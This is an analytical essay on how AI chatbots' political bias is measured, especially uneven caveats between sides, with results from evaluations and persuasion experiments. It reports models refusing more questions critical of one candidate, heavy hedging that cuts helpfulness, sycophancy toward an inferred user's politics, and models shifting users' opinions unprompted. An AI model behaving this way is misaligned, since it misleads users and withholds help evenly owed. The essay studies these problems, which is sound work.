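| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
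|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The middle column comes closest to a count of caveats, but it averages over both political sides. Claude Opus 4.1's 46% could be 46% on each side, or 60% on one and 32% on the other. The even-handedness score might reveal the second pattern, but only if the grader rates an answer with more concessions as less helpful. Two essays of equal length and detail could be rated even-handed even if only one conceded anything.

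Anthropic chose not to compare caveats more strictly, noting that models would rarely pass if both answers had to contain a word like "although" in exactly the same position, because wording varies even between balanced answers. That is a good reason not to compare the position of single words in single pairs, but averages could still be compared, since random differences in wording should mostly cancel out over 1,350 pairs.

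### Can an AI model grade political answers?

Anthropic used a Claude model to grade both Claude models and their competitors, so it also tried other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

These agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92% is well above that, but the graders could still often disagree about the few pairs that might be biased. AI graders may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

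Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave the models. The correlation between the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Agreement was lowest on the last criterion, which is mostly about caveats.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements between graders, which were largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer made an argument and the other said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude failed such pairs because only one side had received an argument. So a caveat without an argument can count as neutral or biased, depending on the grader.

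*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, tested nine AI models as graders on deliberately difficult cases from several tasks, including Anthropic's hedging scale. When the researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to it, the graders changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, averaged over all the tasks. When the researchers falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, the graders changed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts about hedging. This doesn't mean that half of the verdicts are wrong, because nobody argues with the grader in an ordinary evaluation. But a grader may have little basis for a verdict even when it gives the same one every time.

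### OpenAI's test: grading one answer at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model reads each answer and scores it from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five axes:

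- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist ("asymmetric coverage")
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common kinds of bias. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

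OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political responses could show bias under the same estimate.

Scoring answers one at a time catches insults and personal opinions better than it catches uneven caveats. Suppose one user asks for the biggest costs of an open border, and the model lists them and adds that economists dispute several. Another user asks for the biggest benefits and gets a list with no such remark. A grader could reasonably approve both answers, since each does what the user asked, and would notice the difference only by comparing them.

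The asymmetric coverage axis also does not apply when the user asked for one side, so it would exclude most persuasive essays, which make up much of Anthropic's test.

OpenAI could compare the answers to its liberal and conservative questions, but the questions differ in more than their politics. One charged liberal question is about why the country funds "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart is about why the military doesn't secure the border. Peter Greene, an English teacher who writes about education, argues in Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* that adding bias to a question changes the question, so the two extremes may not deserve similar answers.

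### Phan and colleagues: separate scores for framing and help

Phan and colleagues use 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "Argue that gun control is good" and "Argue that Second Amendment rights is good". They combine 50 pairs of topics with four words (good, bad, right and wrong) and five ways of phrasing the request.

One AI judge reads both answers and looks for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques. Several involve caveats, such as hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly, making a point and immediately undercutting it with "but", or calling an issue complex only when the plain conclusion is unwelcome. The judge rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Sentiment Consistency is the average rating, converted to a percentage.

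Another judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The average rating is called Helpfulness Consistency. A single brief caveat doesn't lower the rating, but several can reduce it to partially helpful, and an answer with so many caveats that no clear position remains is rated unhelpful.

Hedging every answer raises a model's framing score, because both sides get the same treatment, but lowers its helpfulness score. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came closest to this pattern. It scored 48.6% for framing, higher than any of the newer commercial models below, but only 24.4% for helpfulness.

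| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after retraining | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These scores are much lower than Anthropic's even-handedness scores, mainly because the framing judge checks for subtle differences. Phan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were even-handed 90% or 91% of the time on Anthropic's prompts.

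The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is a little misleading because the score is an average over single answers. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. Only a score near 100% guarantees that both sides got similar help. The framing percentage doesn't show which side benefited either, although the judge records a direction for each pair.

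Phan and colleagues repeated the grading with three other AI judges, and the retrained Qwen model came first on both scores every time. Some commercial models' framing ranks changed with the judge, although the paper says the ranking of models stayed the same. GPT-5.5 ranked third of the six commercial models when it was the judge and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Small differences between commercial models therefore mean little.

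Helpfulness also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when the prompt began "Argue that" and 38.9% when it began "Tell me how". A user who wants an argument may get a set of caveats instead if the prompt begins with "Tell me how".

### The reward behind the retrained model

Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. They used reinforcement learning, which makes better-rewarded answers more likely. They call the method Political Consistency Training.

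Half of the prompts asked how good or bad a political position or figure was. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the helpfulness of each answer to these prompts from 0 to 5, which corresponded to rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. Refusals and extreme hedging received the lowest scores, so the model being trained was penalized for excessive caveats.

The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each topic, Gemini had already written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and another with a hidden right-wing slant. It then judged where the new answer fell between the two. The reward was:

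reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

An answer earned 4 points for balance if it was at the midpoint, 2 if it was mildly slanted and 1 if it was strongly slanted. It earned 3 points for helpfulness if it was substantive, 1 if it was vague and noncommittal, and 0 if it was broken.

| | Substantive | Fence-sitting | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Mildly slanted | 6 | 2 | 0 |
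| Strongly slanted | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the points discourages vague answers. A balanced but vague answer earns 4, while a substantive answer with a mild slant earns 6. If the points were added, both would earn 5, and the model could score just as well by hedging everything.

A model can apparently become much more even-handed without using fewer caveats. After retraining, even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts rose from 82% to 98% and refusals fell from 4% to zero, while the share of answers that volunteered opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%.

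Part of the improvement is due to overlap between the test and the training. Both included prompts phrased "Tell me how good X is", and the judges used the same list of techniques in both. But the model also improved on phrasings it had not trained on and on Anthropic's prompts, so it did more than memorise a format.

A more basic problem is that "balanced" means halfway between two deliberately slanted answers from Gemini, one left-wing and one right-wing. If the left-wing answer was only mildly slanted and the right-wing one was extreme, the midpoint would lean right, and even an exact midpoint might not match the evidence.

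Phan and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, which was to give Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its website. This raised its framing score from 39.3% to 50.8%. But its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, with many fully helpful answers becoming only partially helpful. The average of the two scores hardly changed.

### Are more caveats better?

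Evaluators disagree about how to score opposing perspectives in an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) charts them with the note "Higher is better". Phan and colleagues report the same measure but consider it largely a matter of style, unrelated to political consistency, and their helpfulness judge penalises long concessions. OpenAI penalises an answer for leaving out legitimate views unless the user wanted only one side.

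Scores for newer Claude models suggest that how often a model acknowledges opposing views can change separately from how evenly it treats each side. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Claude Sonnet 5 gave opposing perspectives at nearly double the rate of Sonnet 4.6, while the two models' even-handedness scores differed by only about a percentage point. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories and for persuasion. According to Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other recent Claude model.

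Anthropic does not say how those extra concessions were divided between left and right. More concessions also don't seem better in every case, since someone who asks for a funny story about a politician probably doesn't want a paragraph defending the politician.

Human ratings give some support to including both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. The researchers define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides, with the approval evenly divided. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met this standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval was less than 10% below their approval of answers that argued only for their own side.

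That format gives each side its own argument, which is different from adding "however" to a one-sided essay. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy. But the study includes the judgement of people who disagree with each other, which Stray and colleagues say the company tests lack. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not, and the lean varied from issue to issue. Because people judged whole answers, the study doesn't show that uneven caveats caused the lean.

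### Counting caveats alone

A direct answer would require counting caveats separately for each political side. The nearest published count compares identity groups. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) examined 4,738 answers per model to questions about human rights, where the expected response was full endorsement. In four of the seven models, how often the model hedged depended significantly on which group the question named. The study asked the same kinds of question about different groups, so its design would be useful for comparing political sides.

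The simplest way to count caveats is with a list of words. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compiled a list of 536 terms for studying medical notes. Three reviewers labelled 386 of them as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. Their agreement was substantial (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without these labels, a count of all 536 terms would treat "definitely" and "maybe" alike.

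Word lists also miss many political caveats. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (2022) notes that politicians can weaken a commitment with an "if" clause or by framing a claim as a question. Word lists can also count words that don't weaken any claim, such as "may" in "critics may object, but they are wrong." A good count would record which claim each caveat limits and how strongly.

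Some researchers instead include caveats in a measure of political stance. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which an answer scores 1 if it presents only one side and 5 if it presents only the other. An answer for the first side scores 2 if it briefly mentions the other side or adds a qualifying statement. If a model argues for the first side with a concession and for the other side without one, its answers score 2 and 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of the neutral 3. The scale detects the slant, but weaker arguments could produce the same average, so the score can't show that caveats caused the slant.

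Anthropic's test already provides most of what is needed to compare caveats on the left and right. Anyone could label each of the public prompts as left or right, leave out refusals so they don't count as extreme hedging, and compare the two groups' average hedging scores. This would show whether one side gets more caveats, but not whether the extra caveats are justified.

### When the evidence is unequal

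The main objection to all these tests is that unequal caveats are sometimes correct. Greene writes that he doesn't need both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. Equal caveats can even be biased under the definition of neutrality used in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the neutrality of the two encyclopedias. That definition, based on Wikipedia's rules, requires an article to present significant views fairly and in proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones.

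Phan and colleagues accept part of this. Their list of techniques includes both false balance (presenting a consensus and a fringe view as equally valid) and applying more scrutiny to one side's claims. When one side has much better evidence, a model risks false balance if it treats both sides the same and uneven scrutiny if it doesn't. The judge has to decide which applies, but its instructions don't include a way to measure the evidence.

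Some of the topic pairs make this comparison difficult. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. The prompts combine every topic with every word, so one asks the model to say how good systemic racism is. If a model objects to that prompt but not to the one about rugged individualism, we can infer little about its politics, because the question itself is strange.

Stray and colleagues deal with the problem by using only questions about values. They contrast "do you favor carbon taxes?" with "is climate change occurring?", and the same subject can supply two pairs that need different treatment:

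| | One request | The other request |
|---|---|---|
| Factual pair | Argue that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming | Argue that natural cycles are the main cause of recent global warming |
| Value-laden pair | Argue that the government should tax carbon | Argue that the government should not tax carbon |

The two requests in the factual pair are worded alike, but the evidence favors one side. A model can write the argument for natural cycles, but it should add that climate scientists overwhelmingly reject it. Adding a matching caveat to the other answer would mislead readers, so a test that required equal caveats would give the worse model a higher score.

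In the value-laden pair, evidence can't settle how to weigh higher fuel bills today against harm to people decades from now. If one argument includes the caveat that reasonable people oppose a carbon tax, the other should include the caveat that reasonable people support one. But both arguments will also contain factual claims, for example about emissions or jobs, and the model should hedge each claim as much as the evidence warrants.

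So a fair test has to compare claims with similar support. In an invented example, a model makes 100 factual claims for the tax and 100 against it across many answers. Experts find that 20 of the claims for the tax and 40 of the claims against it are doubtful. The model hedges 75% of doubtful claims and 5% of well-supported ones, whichever side they favour.

| | For the tax | Against the tax |
|---|---|---|
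| Doubtful claims hedged | 15 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Well-supported claims hedged | 4 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| All claims hedged | 19 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

The model applied the same standard to both sides, although the last row looks like bias. A second model that hedged 19 claims on each side would look even, but it would leave at least 21 of the 40 doubtful claims against the tax unhedged and might miss only one of the 20 doubtful claims for it.

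A fair test must also hold the user's apparent identity constant. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions from political surveys. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had about an eighth as much effect, possibly because the models already responded as if the user wanted a liberal answer.

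The study did not measure caveats, but the same tendency could distort a count of them. A request to defend gun rights may suggest that the user owns a gun, and the model may tailor its answer to that user by leaving out concessions. A tester could check for this by stating the same user identity in requests for and against gun rights, then repeating both with the opposite identity. The two requests also have to match in strength of wording, type of task and any system prompt.

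Someone still has to decide which claims are doubtful, and in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) propose panels of experts with different political views. They sort prompts into factual, directed, loaded and normative, and set a separate standard of neutrality for each type. In their test on news answers, experts applying the standards had an agreement score of 0.72, and an AI judge built to follow the standards scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on similar scales with a maximum of 1.

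Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own models. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts would at least make the decisions about evidence easier to challenge. If their experts still disagree after consulting a larger group, a majority vote decides. On a disputed political claim, that vote could build the panel's slant into the test, so for a count of caveats it may be better to set such claims aside and report the results with and without them.

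## Does uneven caveating move opinions?

A direct test of whether uneven caveats change opinions would give people the same facts and arguments, vary only which side carries the caveats, and measure attitudes afterwards. Counting uneven caveats in a model's answers can't show whether they have this effect. In such a test, one group might read that a carbon tax would cut emissions, "though economists disagree about how much", and that it would raise fuel bills. Another group would read the same claims with the caveat attached to the one about fuel bills. If the first group ended up less supportive of the tax, the position of the caveat would be the likely cause.

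A brief search of preprints found no experiment that directly tests whether uneven caveats move opinions. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the claim rests on indirect evidence.

Some experiments come fairly close to testing this. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw no summary. But the summaries differed in what they argued, so readers may have responded to the content rather than to how cautious the wording was.

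In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models retold a text many times, each working from the previous version. The text discussed whether a university should host a controversial speaker, and its arguments about free speech, educational value, safety and the university's reputation all survived the retelling. People then read either the original or the final version. Safety concerns mattered more to those who read the final version (4.43, compared with 4.00), while free speech and educational value mattered about as much to both groups. So rewording can shift what readers think is important even when the arguments stay the same. The retelling probably changed much more than the caveats, though, so this is only a hint that uneven caveating could have a similar effect.

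### Concessions with and without an answer

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which mention them. Adding a concession turns a one-sided message into a two-sided one. Its effect depends on what the writer does next:

> A carbon tax would cut emissions. It would also raise fuel bills.

> A carbon tax would cut emissions. It would also raise fuel bills, but the government could return the money to households.

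*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, which compared both kinds of two-sided message with one-sided ones. The results are correlations (*r*), and a positive number means the two-sided message persuaded people more. The last two columns convert these correlations using *d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) and assuming a standard deviation of 27 points on a 100-point attitude scale, as in the UK chatbot experiment described earlier.

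| What the message does with opposing arguments | Studies | *r* | *d* | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions and answers them | 42 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +4.3 |
| Mentions them without answering | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −2.7 |

O'Keefe's explanation is that a writer who raises an objection without answering it gives readers a reason to disagree. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order with 17 messages. Answered concessions persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages and then unanswered concessions.

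On topics other than advertising, an unanswered concession did not clearly make up for this by making the writer seem honest, as it did not significantly change the writer's credibility. Writers who answered the objection gained both credibility and agreement.

A caveat can therefore make an argument more or less persuasive. Suppose a model adds concessions to most of its arguments for gun control and to few of its arguments for gun rights. Leaving those concessions unanswered probably weakens the case for gun control, but answering them may strengthen it. In that second case, someone who only counted concessions would conclude that the model was slanted against gun control even though its readers were moving towards it.

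Caveats can also leave an answer without a conclusion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that messages were more persuasive when they stated a conclusion explicitly (*r* = 0.10 across 17 studies) and when their conclusion was more specific (*r* of about 0.10 across 18 studies). If a model ends one side's essay with a clear recommendation and the other's with "it depends on your values", the missing conclusion could matter more than an unanswered concession.

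Results vary widely around these averages. In a new comparison between a two-sided and a one-sided message, *r* could plausibly fall between about −0.28 and +0.27. The studies also predate chatbots. Phan and colleagues note that people often see language models as neutral authorities. Such readers might take a chatbot's concession as a statement of fact but see the same words from a campaigner as a tactic, so the concession's effect could be larger or smaller than in the older studies.

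### A voice conversation about feminism

A model that favours one side might shift its users' opinions even if it isn't told to persuade them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested this with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), before and after talking aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, the model had no assigned stance. For a second group, it was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and for a third, that it had gone too far, in each case only if the position was tenable. It was not told to persuade either of these two groups. A control group recorded their own views instead of talking to an AI.

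| | No assigned stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion compared with the control group | −0.37 | −0.96 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the model introduced evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations in which the model addressed the user's stated reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |

Negative numbers mean people moved towards "not far enough". All three changes were statistically significant. Even when it was assigned no stance, the model moved opinions in the feminist direction, by the equivalent of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval about 1 to 6).

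The model also argued differently depending on its position. When its position was "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups. It dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the others. When the user disagreed with the "too far" position, the model addressed the user's reasons only 24.5% of the time.

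The experiment can't isolate the effect of the uneven caveats, though opinions appear to have shifted to match them, because the researchers assigned only the model's stance. Hedging, dodging and weaker engagement occurred together in the "too far" conversations, and any of them could have made those conversations less persuasive. The hedging could also be a result of weak arguments. Frantzi and colleagues point out that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, and speakers with weak arguments tend to hedge.

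Comparing the other two groups gives a further reason for doubt. The model hedged about as often with no assigned stance as when it argued "not far enough" (the difference was not significant), yet opinions moved more than twice as far when it argued "not far enough". Something other than the amount of hedging must explain that gap, possibly the model's greater use of evidence.

The measure of hedging is also coarse. An AI judge recorded whether each conversation contained "softened, cautious, or humble-sounding language", so one polite phrase in ten minutes could count as much as twenty serious caveats. The percentages don't show which side's claims the model hedged. When it had no assigned stance, the model could have moved people by hedging one side more, by choosing better arguments for the other, or in some other way.

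A better design would randomly assign the rhetoric itself. This is feasible, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly gave some models one of eight persuasion strategies and measured attitudes on the same scale before and after the conversation. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with caveats on only one side of a dispute.

### Do ordinary political answers change opinions?

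In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) took up the same question during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. They had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump before and after the conversation.

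Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It moved most among voters who had split their points equally, reaching 54.2. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Talking to a model raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, relative to a group of 240 people who only wrote down their political thoughts.

In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found several kinds of unevenness that could produce such a shift. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of those about Trump's. They also wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies and used more positive language about them. The researchers did not count caveats and say they can't tell which feature of the conversations moved voters.

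Phan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that leading models "frequently manipulate users' opinions", and they argue that the models do so through covert techniques such as selective caveats. The experiment supports the first claim only in that opinions moved, and it did not test whether covert techniques moved them.

There is only weak evidence that a subtler slant moved Trump supporters more. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models but moved them least, and some of them complained about its bias. However, the overall correlation between the answers' slant and Trump supporters' shift was weak and not significant (*p* = 0.389). Among neutral voters, a stronger slant went with a larger shift (*p* = 0.002), the opposite of what one would expect if influence depended on subtlety.

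A more recent experiment detected no influence from ordinary answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss a policy issue with a model and measured whether they moved towards the position the model expressed in surveys. When told to argue for one side, the model shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations where it had no such instructions. Without the instructions, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out any as large as the smallest they had decided in advance would matter.

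This is the strongest evidence against a large effect from uneven caveats. If an ordinary conversation, with its caveats, choice of arguments and tone, produces no detectable shift in opinion, the caveats alone probably have little effect in one conversation. They could still matter if something else in the conversation pushed opinion the other way.

Aldahoul and colleagues may have tested for movement in the wrong direction. They placed the models politically by asking them to pick an answer, such as supporting or opposing a policy, but a model that picks the liberal answer in a survey might still put more caveats on liberal arguments in conversation. Differences in topic may also explain the conflict with the other two experiments. Potter and colleagues asked about two candidates, and Frantzi and colleagues asked a broad question on which many people may feel some social pressure to give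 the progressive answer. Views of a candidate and social pressure may have less influence on answers to a narrow policy question.

### Do readers notice slant and discount it?

One reply to worries about slant is that readers can detect it in a single answer, at least when someone asks them to look for it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

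But Harrison's example is overt. An Alibaba model said the death penalty should be abolished and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful", and people saw less bias and trusted them more. So readers seem to take caveats as a sign of fairness. If a model adds such wording to only one side's arguments, each answer with it may look especially balanced.

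Readers who do suspect bias resist persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, February 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued against that view over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

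| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the mistaken view (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party, light version | −0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Biased against your party, strong version | −0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Both messages reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. People who saw the strong version stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

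Even so, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. People also discounted the model's arguments indiscriminately, even though it had instructions to stay truthful and was arguing for the view most economists hold. Judged against that view, people who resisted the arguments were more likely to stay wrong. As with the warnings about persuasion discussed earlier, people changed their minds less without necessarily judging better.

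We can learn little from either study about a slant that shows only across many answers. Participants in the first study judged answers one at a time, and those in the second were told about the bias. A user who sees only a few answers has almost no chance of spotting such a slant, so she can't correct for it.

Unevenness is easier to see when both sides appear in the same text. In *Lost Before Translation*, the text about the speaker scored 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, and the retold version scored 4.46 (*d* = 1.78). Safety concerns still gained importance, so noticing the imbalance did not fully protect people from it. People may not notice the imbalance at all when each side appears in a separate conversation. Frantzi and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive whichever stance it took, although its actual influence varied a good deal.

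General distrust of AI may offer some protection. Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, even when nobody had told them it was. In Potter and colleagues' study, voters who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while less trusting voters moved 1.0. But that protection may not last. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over time, apparently because people remember the argument but forget its source.

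### How small effects could add up

People may ask a chatbot about the same issue many times, so a shift in opinion too small to detect in one conversation could still add up. No study seems to have measured this cumulative effect for caveats, but a rough calculation shows what the effect would depend on.

Take the invented model from earlier that adds a concession to 70% of its arguments for gun control and 50% of its arguments for gun rights. Assume that it leaves all of them unanswered and that each costs an argument 2.7 points of persuasion, as in the older research. The extra concessions then reduce the average effect of each argument for gun control by:

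0.20 × 2.7 = 0.54 points out of 100

An entire ordinary conversation moved opinions by about 2 to 4 points in the experiments by Potter and Frantzi, and by no detectable amount in the one by Aldahoul. Caveats could therefore account for half a point, but that estimate may be too high.

Now suppose a reader asks for the case for gun control twice a month for a year. Let *s* be the shift from one answer, *k* the share of the accumulated shift that remains when she reads the next answer, and *n* the number of answers. Just after the last one:

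total shift = *s* × (1 − *kⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

| Share of the shift that remains until the next answer | Total after 24 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points |
| 80% | 2.7 points |
| 90% | 5.0 points |
| All of it | 13.0 points |

The total depends far more on how quickly the effect fades than on how often she asks. If half the effect fades between answers, asking every week instead would hardly change the total, unless she also forgot less over the shorter gap. Evidence on fading is mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the effects of political persuasion usually fade quickly, but Potter and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months.

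The bottom row is an upper limit, reached only if no effect fades and the twenty-fourth concession has as much effect as the first. Someone who has read ten times that criminals can get guns illegally learns little from reading it again. If each answer had only 80% of the effect of the one before, the total could never exceed 2.7 points, even with no fading. Friends, news and other sources would also influence her opinion, in different directions. A range from zero to about 5 points seems reasonable under these assumptions, with the lower half more likely.

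The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If the model answered every concession, each would add about 4.3 points of persuasion instead of removing 2.7, and the same uneven pattern would move the reader towards gun control by about 0.9 points per answer. If the model left roughly 60% of concessions unanswered and answered 40%, the two effects would nearly cancel, and clearly slanted caveats would have almost no effect on readers' views on guns.

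## How a caveat policy could be tested on readers

A developer can test a caveat rule by giving some readers answers that follow it and other readers the same answers without the caveats. An outside group can run most of this test using saved answers. The rule has to be specific, because "hedge when appropriate" doesn't determine which answers get a hedge.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be more careful about medicine doses, so it writes this rule: "If the model's confidence in a dose is below 90%, add 'I'm not sure about this dose' to the sentence." The chatbot's answers also end with "This is general information and not medical advice", and the company wants to know whether to drop that line. The company and all its results are invented.

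The company next lists the claims the rule would mark. It collects several hundred answers about doses, asks pharmacists to check them, and finds that the rule marks 60% of the wrong doses and 10% of the right ones. If those shares had been nearly equal, the company could have ended the test there, because the hedges would barely have helped readers tell wrong doses from right ones.

The company then asks readers to judge the chance that each dose is right, from 0 to 100, to measure belief. It also asks them to choose a dose for a fictional patient, which measures reliance, and records whether they open the packet leaflet first, which measures checking. It asks about trust in the chatbot separately. It doesn't ask readers whether the caveats influenced them, because people report being influenced even by disclaimers they never saw.

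Before randomly assigning readers to groups, the company publishes which results would make it keep or cut each caveat. This stops it from choosing a convenient standard afterwards, though the standard may still be somewhat arbitrary. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned their experiment to detect a 25% reduction in persuasion and admitted that they had "no scientific justification for this number". A company can make its standard a little less arbitrary by estimating how many people would follow a wrong dose.

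### Testing right and wrong answers

The company randomly assigns readers to see the hedges, the disclaimer, both or neither. Everyone reads ten right answers and ten wrong ones, drawn at random from the full list. Half of all readers see the hedges and half don't, and the same is true of the disclaimer, so the whole sample helps to measure the effect of each.

Only the caveats should differ between groups. In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues used three kinds of message that included descriptions, and kept their average lengths within about two words of one another. Length matters because people are more confident in longer explanations.

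The main outcome is discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

A test could measure how much more readers believe true claims than false ones, just as discrimination measures how much more often they accept correct answers than incorrect ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend this measure in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, because general distrust would look like a success in a test with only false claims. Such distrust could do more harm than good, since people see far more true claims than false ones.

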